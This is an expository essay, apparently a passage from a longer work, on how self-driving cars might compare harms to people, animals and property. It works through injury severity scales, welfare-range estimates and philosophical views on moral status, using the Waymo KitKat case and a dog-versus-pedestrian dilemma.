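# Comparing harms to people, animals and property in machine decisions: moral status, harm severity and a common scale

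## The choice a machine faces and the terms for describing it

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and other machines that move among people can injure people, kill animals and damage property. Designers try to prevent all these harms, but sometimes a machine cannot avoid them all, and more often lowering one risk raises another. Designers then need some view about how much harm to an animal or damage to property counts compared with harm to a person. One proposal is to score each harm by multiplying a number for the victim's moral standing by a number for how bad the harm is for that victim. Both numbers are controversial, as is the decision to multiply them.

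Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi killed a cat called KitKat in San Francisco's Mission District. KitKat had lived for six years at a corner shop, Randa's Market, and some neighbours called him the mayor of 16th Street. Three days later, Waymo confirmed the death and said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat, Mission bodega cat*, 2025).

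Footage from the shop's camera, which the owner released in December, shows that KitKat was under the stationary car, near its front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before the car drove off (Mission Local, 2025). According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a passer-by, Meg Brigman, crouched at the front of the car and tried to lure him out, but he retreated towards the back. She moved away, then the car pulled out and a rear tyre hit him.

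The car seems to have failed at perception and inference. Nothing in these reports suggests that it weighed the cat's life against anything, so giving cats a higher value in the software would probably not have helped. A Waymo spokeswoman told The New York Times that the cars have no sensors underneath and, like cars with human drivers, no view of the road below them. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Mission Local that such cars lack object permanence, the understanding that a thing is still there once it is out of sight. Brigman thinks a human driver would have seen her kneeling and asked what was wrong. Waymo's defenders answer that human drivers kill hundreds of animals in the city every year.

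### A dog, a person and a parked car

For a case with a real choice in it, one can turn to Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, who ask how an algorithm should decide between killing a dog with near certainty and taking a 5% risk of injuring a person. They leave the scene blank, so suppose that a dog runs into a narrow street, too close for the brakes, while a woman stands at the left-hand kerb. Their question has two options. An empty car parked on the right adds a third and brings property into it. The self-driving car can:

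- brake in its lane and almost certainly kill the dog;
- swerve left, which spares the dog and carries a 5% risk of injuring the woman;
- swerve right, which spares them both and certainly wrecks the side of the parked car.

Hitting the parked car is probably the easy answer if it is empty and the swerve is safe for the passengers. The choice is harder if the parked car is an ambulance. Choosing between the dog and the woman is hard in any case, partly because "injuring" is undefined. A 5% risk of a bruise weighs very differently against a dog's life than a 5% risk of a broken spine does.

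Sütfeld and colleagues raise the question to support what they call a value-of-life scale, which gives each kind of person, animal or object a single value. They think such a scale could help where the probabilities differ as widely as they do here. They also suspect the public would tolerate it for animals, since people do not seem to mind valuing species differently.

### Terms

A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, or whose interests count for its own sake. People are moral patients, and on the usual view so is a dog, because it can suffer and its life can go well or badly for it. Moral status is the standing that makes a being's interests count in this way. On some views, moral status comes in degrees, so a dog has some but less than a person, while on others, a being either has it or lacks it.

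Harm severity is how bad a harm is for its victim, before anyone adjusts for how much that victim counts. A broken leg is more severe than a bruise for both a dog and a person.

The parked car is not a moral patient. Nothing is good or bad for the car itself, and nobody can wrong it. Damage to it matters because of its effects on people. The owner may pay for the repair or miss a day's work, or a sick person may wait longer because the car was an ambulance. Comparing a wrecked door with a dead dog therefore means comparing what some people lose with what the dog loses.

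A pet's death harms both the animal and the people who cared about it. KitKat's death harmed him, and it also harmed the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, and the neighbours who built a memorial of candles, flowers and canned cat food. KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor Calls for Robotaxi Reform After Waymo Kills Neighborhood Cat* (2025) describes one political response, a city supervisor's call to let counties vote on whether robotaxis may operate. Counting only people's grief and anger would treat the cat as property and give no weight to the death of a stray that nobody missed.

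Two harms are comparable if we can rank them as better, worse or equal, even without a shared unit. They are commensurable if a single unit measures both, so that we can say how many times worse one is than the other. A person might be sure that killing a human being is worse than killing a dog but have no idea whether it is ten times worse or ten thousand times worse. If she thinks that question has no answer, she holds that the two harms are comparable but not commensurable.

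How much one can do with a set of numbers depends on the kind of scale they come from:

- An ordinal scale fixes only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal: the winner beat the runner-up, but the places do not show whether the gap was a second or ten minutes.
- An interval scale fixes order and the relative size of differences. Temperature in Celsius works like this. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only the point where water freezes. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the apparent doubling is gone.
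- A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios mean something. A 20-kilogram dog weighs twice as much as a 10-kilogram dog, and it still does in pounds.

An ordinal scale is enough for comparing harms that are certain to happen. The choice between the dog and the woman requires more, because the woman has only a 5% chance of being injured. Someone who knows only that injuring the woman is worse than killing the dog cannot tell whether a 5% chance of injuring her is also worse, unless they hold that any risk to a person, however small, is worse than any harm to a dog.

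A status weight is a number meant to represent how much a given harm counts because of who suffers it. Under the product rule, a harm's badness equals the victim's status weight times the severity of the harm, multiplied by its probability when the harm is uncertain. The parked car has no status weight, so damage to it counts only as harm to the people affected.

### Whether crash dilemmas are worth studying

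Several philosophers and some people in the car industry think cases like this one are a distraction. Discussions of such cases usually refer to the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Nyholm (2023) reviews the debate over whether we can learn anything about self-driving cars from such cases in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

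He reports that industry representatives have complained that such crashes are very unlikely and that dwelling on them stifles innovation. Two philosophers have given more specific reasons for doubt. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car is unlikely to end up in such a dilemma at speeds slow enough to allow a meaningful choice, and that at higher speeds it will not have the control to choose. Rebecca Davnall argues that when a car in good working order cannot stop in time, braking hard is always safer than swerving. If she is right, her argument rules out two of the three options above, and the car should hit the dog as slowly as it can.

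Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives two replies to the objection that trolley cases are irrelevant because they will never occur. The standard reply is that plausible cases do exist. For example, a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either brake and collide with the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Keeling himself grants, for the sake of argument, that no such case will ever occur, but denies that this makes the cases irrelevant. The ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in many real gases, even though no real gas is ideal. He thinks an invented crash can similarly isolate one feature of an action and show whether it matters morally.

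Keeling gives the example of a motorcyclist who is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to do this. Keeling assumes that it is permissible for the car to brake instead, and infers that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters.

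The analogy with gases is helpful, but it may make thought experiments seem easier to test than they are. Physicists can check the gas law against real gases and find where it fails, but it is less clear what would count as checking a verdict about an imaginary motorcyclist against real traffic.

Nyholm's own objections, which he first made with Jilles Smids in 2016, concern risk and responsibility rather than how rare trolley cases are. In a trolley case everyone knows what each choice will lead to, but the people who program a car have to work with probabilities and with harms of unknown size. A teacher can also ask students to ignore responsibility, but nobody can ignore it after a real crash. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm make the related point that a person whose recklessness created the danger may fairly bear more of the risk.

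Keeling replies to the objection about risk that designers must decide what makes an outcome bad before they can work out how bad a risk of it is. The dog-or-person case partly avoids this objection because it includes the 5% figure, though a real car would rarely have such an exact number. The objection about responsibility still applies because, although a dog cannot be reckless, its owner can let it run loose beside a busy road, and a pedestrian can step out against the lights.

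Despite these objections, Nyholm concludes that the comparison is useful, if only because working out where it fails helps to show what matters in real crashes, but he asks that people not use it as their only method. His survey also includes a more basic objection from Nassim JafariNaimi, who holds that framing the issue this way reduces ethical questions to numbers and quantities. Her objection applies directly to the product rule, and it would hold even if such dilemmas happened every day.

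Ordinary driving provides the strongest answer to the objection that such choices are rare. Sütfeld and colleagues count any decision that risks harm to a person or an animal as an ethical one, including when to take a small risk in overtaking a cyclist. Keeling gives the example of how heavily to brake before a crossing when a pedestrian might step out. Similarly, braking hard for a cat may save it but also raises the chance of a rear-end collision. The choice is a trade-off between a risk to an animal and a risk to people even if the car never swerves, and the designers have to set the threshold for braking hard.

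A car's choice of speed is another example. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, where the speed limit was 25 mph according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026) relays Waymo's account that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before it hit the child, whose injuries were minor. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it carries about an eighth of the energy it carries at 17. The car did not have to choose between victims, but its speed before the child appeared greatly affected how bad the collision could be, and a lower speed would have delayed other road users a little.

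Decisions companies make long before a journey have similar effects. *Koppla husdjuren*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reports that Tesla runs its robotaxis only until 11 p.m. and connects the early finish with how well cameras see in the dark. According to the article, Elon Musk said the main problem the company is trying to solve is how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night. Stopping at 11 p.m. lowers the risk to cats but leaves late passengers to get home some other way. Fitting sensors under a car, which Zeidan asked for after KitKat's death, would cost money and might protect a small child as well as a cat.

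Sütfeld and colleagues argue that, with over a billion cars in use worldwide, a situation that is very unlikely for any one car becomes highly probable across a fleet running the same software. They infer this from the volume of traffic, without counting such crashes, so it is a reason to expect some dilemmas but does not show how many. They also do not think designers could escape the problem by making cars cautious enough to avoid every collision, because owners might switch such a system off and other drivers might take risks to get past it.

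The critics can accept most of this. Himmelreich wants more attention to mundane traffic situations, and he could say that these examples are a reason to study braking and speed and leave the crash cases alone. He also expects people to disagree so deeply about how cars should handle risk that they need a political settlement more than an ethical theory. That is a fair point about who should decide, but a decision still has to be made, since even a simple rule like "always stay in the lane", an example from Sütfeld and colleagues, determines what happens to the dog.

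## Harm severity, within one species and across species

To apply the product rule, designers need a number for the severity of each harm. Crash researchers have scored the severity of injuries to people for decades. Much less information is available for dogs and cats, and any comparison across species depends on assumptions about what animals feel and what they lose by dying.

### What harm is

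Philosophers discuss the counterfactual comparative account more than any other definition of harm. On this account, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the size of the harm is the difference between the two. If the car brakes in its lane and kills the dog, the dog loses the value that the rest of its life would have had for it.

The philosopher Ben Bradley describes a case in which the counterfactual account of harm goes wrong. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack had not, so the heart attack did not leave him worse off, and on the counterfactual account it did him no harm. Similarly, suppose a car kills a dog, and a second car is following so closely that it would have killed the dog a moment later. On the same account,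 the first car did the dog almost no harm, even though it killed the dog, and the second did none because the dog was already dead.

The account also does not clearly distinguish harm from a failure to help. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but few people would say that Batman harmed him.

Bradley concludes that we should replace the notion of harm with better-behaved ones. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to repair it instead. On their definition, an act harms a victim if two things are true:

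- the victim ends up below a default level of well-being;
- the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The analysis uses a technical definition of "caused" that lets us hold some facts fixed while imagining the alternative. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The default resolves the golf clubs example, because Robin had no reason to expect any clubs, so having none does not put him below the default. If Batman had bought him a set every season for years, the default would probably be different.

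To turn this into a quantity, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's *Quantifying Harm* (2022) uses a short formula:

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

Here u is the victim's actual well-being, u′ is their well-being in the alternative outcome, and d is the default. The harm is how far the victim's well-being falls below the default or the alternative, whichever is lower. If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest value that any of them gives.

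Beckers and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose passenger, Bob, is supposed to get 10 seconds' warning before he has to take over. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it would hit in 8 seconds, so it steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. His well-being is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. On the simple counterfactual account, steering into the fence benefited Bob, since doing nothing would have left him at 0. With a default of 1, the formula gives a harm of 0.5. Beckers and colleagues add that the manufacturer could call this harm justified because the alternative was worse. Bob could reply that the car should have alerted him anyway, and that he would have steered round the obstacle.

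Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) consider this definition too permissive in *Counterfactual Harm*. They hold that causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient, and object that taking the largest number over all alternatives assumes the worst case. They prefer to compare what an agent did with a single default action.

The disagreement changes how much harm is counted. In one example, a disease kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but doctors favour Treatment 1. Richens and his co-authors take no treatment as the default and find that Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues get 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment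 2, because they also count a patient who dies under Treatment 1 when Treatment 2 would have cured her. They point out that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who withholds treatment from everyone is counted as causing no harm.

That objection also applies to cars. If the default action is to brake in the lane, a car that brakes and kills the dog does not count as harming it, even if the car could easily have swerved. A default level of well-being, such as being alive and uninjured, avoids this result and seems better for scoring crashes, though designers still have to choose the level and defend it.

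The natural way to weigh uncertain harms is to multiply each by its probability, but Beckers and colleagues show that people often do not reason this way. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. They score a quick safe trip at 1, a slower safe trip at 0.9 and death at minus one million. The slower speed then has the lower expected harm, but most people want a car that drives at the limit. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by assuming that people treat the tiny probability as zero. This may describe drivers well, but it is a poor rule for a company whose cars make hundreds of millions of trips, because some of those trips will be fatal.

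### Injury scales and speed

Crash researchers measure injury severity, which is narrower than loss of well-being. They mostly use the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which dates from 1969 and belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). A trained coder rates each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). According to AAAM's *AIS FAQ's*, level 6 applies only to specific injuries and is not a code for a patient who has died. Since the scale rates injuries one at a time, researchers often describe a victim by their highest injury rating, the maximum AIS (MAIS). MAIS3+ means at least one injury is rated 3 or higher.

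A car has to predict the injuries a collision would cause, usually from the change in speed, written Δv, that a person or vehicle undergoes in the collision. A pedestrian hit by a car goes from walking pace to roughly the car's speed almost at once, so the pedestrian's Δv is close to the impact speed. When two cars collide, Δv also depends on their masses, and the lighter car undergoes the larger change. Researchers use records of real crashes to fit a curve that gives the probability of serious injury at each Δv.

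*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a decision procedure that uses thresholds from two such sources. The procedure typically counts a collision as severe once the probability of a MAIS3+ injury reaches 10%.

| Collision | Threshold Δv (m/s) | In mph |
|---|---|---|
| Car hits pedestrian | 6.94 | 15.5 |
| Between vehicles, frontal | 7.78 | 17.4 |
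| Between vehicles, rear | 10.56 | 23.6 |
| Between vehicles, driver's side | 5.56 | 12.4 |
| Between vehicles, passenger's side | 6.39 | 14.3 |

The paper's text makes clear that these are thresholds for severe injury, although one caption calls them fatality thresholds. The pedestrian figure uses a stricter test, an Injury Severity Score above 9. That score is the sum of the squared AIS levels of the three most severely injured body regions, so a single level 3 injury gives exactly 9 and does not qualify.

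The Waymo car in Santa Monica was travelling slightly above the pedestrian threshold when it began to brake and far below it when it hit the child. One would expect minor injuries at that speed, though a single case does little to test a threshold.

These thresholds are averages over the people in the records. The figures for collisions between vehicles come from front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 who were wearing seat belts. Pedestrians' injuries depend heavily on their age and on the height of the car's bonnet. Evans and colleagues also warn that the data come from a few countries and that investigators often have to estimate the vehicles' speeds.

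To score harm for decisions, Evans and colleagues multiply the change in speed, Δv, by a vulnerability constant, 1/(1 − P), where P is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. In their worked example the constant is about 1.11 above the threshold and 1 below it, so the score is little more than Δv. A pedestrian hit at 5.63 m/s gets a harm score of 5.63, and one hit at 14.1 m/s gets 15.7. The faster collision's score is less than three times the slower one's, although its impact energy is more than six times as great. Evans and colleagues admit that the constant is an imperfect stopgap, since public crash databases lack the speeds needed to fit a better one. They also define harm as something that happens to a human being, so the dog would have no score.

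### From injury levels to fractions of a death

The numbers on the AIS are ordinal. The Encyclopedia of Clinical Neuropsychology's *Abbreviated Injury Scale* (2017) explicitly warns that the step from level 1 to level 2 is not the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The entry also describes the levels as a ranking of threat to life, which can differ from how bad an injury is to live with. For example, a crushed hand may never threaten a person's life but could end their career.

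The US Department of Transportation converts each level into a fraction of a death so that it has numbers it can add and multiply when comparing safety measures. The Department of Transportation (2011) published the fractions below, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, still uses them in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025).

| Level | Name | Fraction of a death |
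|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 0.003 |
| 2 | Moderate | 0.047 |
| 3 | Serious | 0.105 |
| 4 | Severe | 0.266 |
| 5 | Critical | 0.593 |
| 6 | Unsurvivable | 1 |

By these figures, a level 4 injury is between five and six times as bad as a level 2 injury, and a level 2 injury is nearly sixteen times as bad as a level 1 injury. The agencies multiply each fraction by the value of a statistical life, the sum they assign to preventing one expected death. For example, the FAA's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis* values a serious injury at $1,386,000, which is 0.105 times $13.2 million.

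The fractions greatly affect the choice between the dog and the woman. A 5% risk of a minor injury to the woman has an expected severity of 0.00015 of a death, while a 5% risk of a critical injury has an expected severity of about 0.03, almost two hundred times as much.

The department credits the fractions to Spicer and Miller (2010), *Uncertainty Analysis of Quality Adjusted Life Years Lost*. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as part of one. Spicer and Miller start from an older index, for which four physicians rated how much each type of injury typically impairs mobility, thinking, daily activities, sensation and appearance, and how much pain it causes. The physicians gave separate ratings for the first year after the injury, years two to five, and later years. Other researchers used data on 452,000 people with occupational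 injuries to add the effect on ability to work. Published surveys supplied the weights for combining these losses into one number.

Survey respondents say, for example, how many years in full health they would accept in place of a longer life with a given disability, or what risk of death they would accept to be rid of it. The answers vary with the method, and Spicer and Miller report a range of weights as well as a median. Some of the weights come from small samples or from people outside the United States.

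A fraction of 0.266 is therefore an average over many injuries and many people's preferences. It may be good enough for a regulator deciding whether to require better brakes, but it is less reliable for a car predicting what will happen to one woman on a kerb. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also gives every death the same value regardless of age, although a child loses more life years than a ninety-year-old. Even so, the fractions form a ratio scale, which the product rule needs.

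Vets also have an injury score, the Animal Trauma Triage score, which dates from 1994. It rates an injured dog or cat on six aspects of its condition, such as breathing and circulation, and a higher total goes with a lower chance of survival. Like the AIS, it is mainly a guide to the threat to life. To convert it into fractions of a death in the way Spicer and Miller do, people would have to estimate, on a dog's behalf, how much of its life it would give up to avoid an injury such as a shattered pelvis.

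### What an animal loses by dying

In his essay *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended the deprivation account, on which death is bad for the one who dies because of the good things it takes away. This is the counterfactual account of harm applied to death. It gives a simple reason why a dog usually loses less than a person by dying. Suppose the dog has seven years ahead of it and the woman at the kerb has 42. If a year were worth as much to each of them, the dog would lose a sixth of what she would. If a year of life contains more good for a person than for a dog, the dog would lose less than a sixth.

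Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), thinks the deprivation account is incomplete. On that account alone, a newborn's death is worse for the victim than a twenty-year-old's, because the newborn loses more years. Many people think the twenty-year-old's death is worse. McMahan explains this with what he calls time-relative interests. How much someone has at stake in their future depends on how good that future would be and on how strongly their present mind is connected to the mind that would enjoy it. Memories, plans, hopes and a stable character strengthen this connection. It is stronger for the twenty-year-old, who has been preparing for her future for years, than for the newborn, who cannot yet think of having one.

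Applying this to the dog means discounting the value of its lost years for weak connections. A dog remembers people and places, has a recognisable character and looks forward to a walk, so the discount is not total. But it probably has no plans for next year, so it has less at stake in that year than the woman does. David Velleman goes further in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), where he doubts that an animal that cannot think of itself as lasting through time loses anything by dying.

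What people do for their pets counts against steeply discounting the harm of an animal's death. Elizabeth Harman, in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death* (2011), considers an animal that needs painful surgery to live. Most people think the surgery can be a kindness if the animal has good years ahead of it. If death were a trivial loss to the animal, it would make more sense to put it down painlessly and spare it the operation. The judgement seems just as strong for a stray in a rescue centre, so it does not seem to depend on owners paying for surgery partly for their own sake.

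These arguments concern the future, so they do not apply to pain. How much a broken leg hurts does not depend on whether the victim has plans for next year. Mammals have similar pain pathways and respond to many of the same painkillers, so it is reasonable to think a dog's fracture hurts a good deal, though this does not show that the pain is as intense as a person's.

A person's understanding can make an injury worse, since she may lie awake worrying about her job or whether she will walk again, but it can also make the harm less severe. Peter Singer notes in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that we can tell a prisoner of war that his captors will not kill him, but cannot tell a wild animal that we are only trying to restrain it, so it may be as terrified as if we meant to kill it. Sahar Akhtar argues in *Animal Pain and Welfare* (2011) that pain can be worse for animals than for us, partly because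 they cannot anticipate its end.

Designers therefore cannot apply one discount to every harm to a dog. Death may be a much smaller loss for the dog than for the woman, while a fracture may be nearly as bad for the dog as for her. A car that slows just enough to maim a dog instead of killing it may leave the dog no better off.

### Welfare ranges

Judging whether a person's pain is worse than a dog's, and by how much, requires some idea of how good and how bad life can feel to each. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states that a kind of animal can experience, and researchers usually set the human range at 1. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published estimates of this range for eleven kinds of farmed animal in 2023. Bob Fischer led the project, and a volume he edited, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), sets out the approach in detail.

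The team worked roughly as follows:

1. They assumed that welfare consists of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and that pleasures and pains of equal intensity matter equally.
2. They listed more than 90 traits that might be evidence of how intense an animal's experiences can be. These are the proxies. Some, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour, concern emotion, and others, such as planning and self-control, concern thinking.
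3. They searched the scientific literature for each proxy in each species and expressed what they found as a probability that the species has the trait.
4. They built several models for turning traits into a range relative to humans. A simple one adds up the traits. Others give more weight to traits that have a close link to pleasure and pain, and one allows that simpler minds might feel things more intensely.
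5. They ran the models many times with different draws from the probabilities, combined the results, and reduced each figure to reflect the chance that the species feels nothing at all.

These are some of the results, with the human range at 1:

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
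| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Honeybee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

By the median estimate, the gap between a chicken's best and worst moments is about a third as wide as a human's. This does not make three chickens' lives worth one human life, because lives also differ in length and are mostly spent far from either extreme. The intervals matter as much as the medians, and for pigs the upper bound is about two hundred times the lower bound. Dogs and cats are not among the eleven animals, so anyone designing a car would have to use another species' figure or repeat the estimation for them.

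A serious worry about the method is that counting traits cannot give ratios. If a species has half the traits on a list, the simplest model gives it about half the human range, but nothing in the biology shows that its worst pain is half as bad as ours. At best, the count seems to support a ranking. Reading it as a ratio is the same mistake as treating a level 4 injury as twice as bad as a level 2 injury, except that we have no survey answers from the animals to correct it. Counting also tends to keep the figures fairly close to 1, because most vertebrates share many traits with us, so it would be hard to detect a true ratio of one to a thousand.

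Other proxies produce very different estimates. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears, in *Quantifying Animal Well-being and Overcoming the Challenge of Interspecies Comparisons* (2020), suggest neuron counts as a workable proxy for a species' capacity for well-being. A dog has around 530 million neurons in its cerebral cortex and a person has around 16 billion, which would put the dog's range at about a thirtieth of ours. The table's median for a pig is about half of ours. Adam Shriver, in a 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, argues against relying on neuron counts. Large brains use many of their neurons for tasks that have little to do with feeling, and he finds no good evidence that more neurons make an experience more intense. He may well be right, but his argument doesn't show that trait counts are a better guide.

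Many philosophers also reject the first assumption, that only experiences matter to welfare. If friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for people in themselves, the human welfare range is wider than the estimates assume, and each animal's range is a smaller fraction of it. Fischer replies that someone in constant agony seems to have a bad life whatever her friendships and achievements, which suggests that pleasure and pain make up a large part of human welfare too. That limits how far the estimates could fall, but they could still fall severalfold.

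In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch doubts that anyone yet has a sound way to compare welfare across species, and he would have panels of citizens judge which precautions are proportionate to a risk of suffering. Fischer's team presents its own figures as provisional. They are useful for testing whether a conclusion holds across a wide range of assumptions, but nobody knows enough to justify programming a car to treat 0.515 as a measurement.

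### Two ways to score the death of a dog

The severity of the dog's death could be scored in two ways. Victim-relative severity is the loss as a share of everything the victim could lose. Death takes everything from the dog, so its death scores 1, as would the woman's. Absolute severity is the size of the loss in units of welfare that are the same for all species.

For the absolute figure, the woman's death again counts as 1. The dog has seven years left, a sixth of her 42. If both live equally close to their best, and we use the pig's median welfare range of about a half for the dog, the dog's death scores a twelfth, or about 0.08. Using neuron counts instead of the pig's median gives 1/180, or about 0.006. Across the pig's full interval, the score ranges from less than 0.001 to about 0.17. McMahan's discount for weak connections to the future would lower all of these figures.

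Non-fatal injuries compare differently from deaths. If a fracture ruins three months for either victim, it takes about 3.6% of the dog's remaining life and 0.6% of the woman's. In victim-relative terms, the fracture therefore scores six times higher for the dog, because dogs have short lives. In absolute terms, the length of the remaining life does not affect the comparison between the fractures. With the borrowed pig figure, the dog's fracture is about half as bad as the woman's, whereas its death was a twelfth as bad as hers.

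The formula in *Quantifying Harm* does not specify which number to use. In Beckers and colleagues' earlier paper, each victim's well-being runs from 0 at worst to 1 at best, which causes no problem when there is only one victim. They acknowledge that adding up harms to different people assumes that a harm of 1 to one person should count the same as a harm of 1 to another. That assumption is what is in dispute when one victim is a person and the other is a dog.

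Suppose a designer gives people a status weight of 1 and dogs a status weight of 0.1. With victim-relative severity, the dog's death scores 0.1, a tenth of the woman's. With absolute severity and the pig's figure, it scores about 0.008, less than a hundredth of hers. A weight of 0.1 therefore can't be interpreted until the designer specifies which kind of severity it multiplies. The status weight has to cover the difference in what the two victims lose if severity is victim-relative. Absolute severity already includes that difference, so lowering the weight because dogs have simpler minds may count it twice.

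## Moral status, and whether it comes in degrees

Besides severity, the product rule needs a status weight. People who think a person should have a higher weight than a dog often run together three separate claims:

- a dog counts morally for its own sake;
- a person counts for more than a dog;
- a person counts for a definite number of times more, such as ten times or a thousand times.

Someone can accept that dogs count but deny that people count for more. Even someone certain that people count for more can think that no number expresses how much more, and designers need that number to use the product rule.

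The easiest claim to defend is that a dog has moral status at all. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, starts from the premise that the harm to a cat is enough to make tormenting it for fun wrong. If so, we have obligations to the cat for its own sake. He argues that a being has moral status if and only if it has interests, and that it has interests if and only if it is sentient, meaning it can have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

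### Views on which status has no degrees

In *All Animals Are Equal*, Peter Singer (1986) defends equal consideration of interests, the view that similar interests count equally no matter who has them. People differ in intelligence, kindness and even how much pleasure and pain they can feel, so if equality depended on our being alike, we would have to give it up. Singer concludes that equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a description of them. We do not think a clever person's toothache matters more than anyone else's, and he sees no better reason to think a human's pain matters more than a dog's equal pain. He uses Richard Ryder's term "speciesism" for giving similar interests less weight because of species, and compares it to racism and sexism.

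Equal consideration does not require equal treatment. Singer points out that talk of a pig's right to vote is meaningless because a pig cannot vote. Equal consideration also does not make every death equally bad. A person may lose far more by dying than a dog does, and on Singer's view the person's death is then worse only because of that greater harm.

Under the product rule, this means giving every victim a status weight of 1 and measuring severity in absolute terms. The right action for the car then depends heavily on the severity figures. If we use the welfare range estimated for pigs, the dog's death scores about 0.08 of a human death and a 5% risk of a critical injury to the woman scores about 0.03, so the car should swerve towards the woman. If we use neuron counts instead, the dog's death scores about 0.006, so the car should brake.

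Many people would refuse to endanger the woman even if they were convinced that the pig figure was right for dogs. That refusal is evidence that they give people a higher moral status than dogs. The familiar judgement that we should save a person before a dog is weaker evidence because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* points out, a stronger reason to save someone may reflect only how much she would lose by dying.

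Tom Regan also denied that status has degrees, but he rejected Singer's utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In a preface in the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), Regan writes that all "subjects-of-a-life" have equal inherent value. A subject-of-a-life is, roughly, a being with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare of its own. He thought normal mammals over a year old clearly qualify, whether or not they can reason about right and wrong.

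Tom Regan argued that we do not believe some people have more inherent value than others. According to a set of course notes, *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights*, he held that Mother Teresa has no more of it than the most unscrupulous car salesperson, and a genius no more than a person with an intellectual disability. If talent and virtue do not give one person more inherent value than another, it is hard to see why they should give a person more than a dog.

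Giving every subject-of-a-life a weight of 1 would still misrepresent Regan. He held that benefits to others, however many we add together, cannot justify intentionally harming one individual, whereas the product rule is designed to make such sums possible. He did, however, compare the sizes of harms. According to Wikipedia's article on him, he thought a healthy dog loses fewer opportunities by dying than a healthy person does, but more than someone in an irreversible coma does. So someone who agrees with Regan about status can still think the car should save the woman if both lives are at stake.

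### The argument for degrees

Shelly Kagan defends the opposite view, which he calls hierarchy, in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). On this view, the same amount of pain matters more in a person than in a dog, and more in a dog than in a fish. Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, gives a short version of his main argument, which can be spelled out like this:

1. A being has moral status because it has certain features, such as the ability to feel pleasure and pain or to set and pursue goals.
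2. These features come in degrees.
3. Unless something prevents it, a being that has these features to a greater degree counts for more.
4. A person has them to a greater degree than a dog.
5. So, unless something prevents it, a person counts for more than a dog.

It is hard to deny that the features come in degrees, or that people have at least some of them to a greater degree than dogs do. A burn may hurt a dog as much as it hurts a person, but only a person can spend ten years training to be a surgeon.

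It is less clear that setting goals is what gives a being moral status. Huub Brouwer and Willem van der Deijl reject the idea in a 2020 review essay on Kagan's book. If they are right and only pleasure and pain matter, the argument is much weaker, because a higher status weight would double-count what absolute severity already includes. Kagan's list of what raises status includes the capacity for well-being, so designers who used it would have to take care not to double-count well-being.

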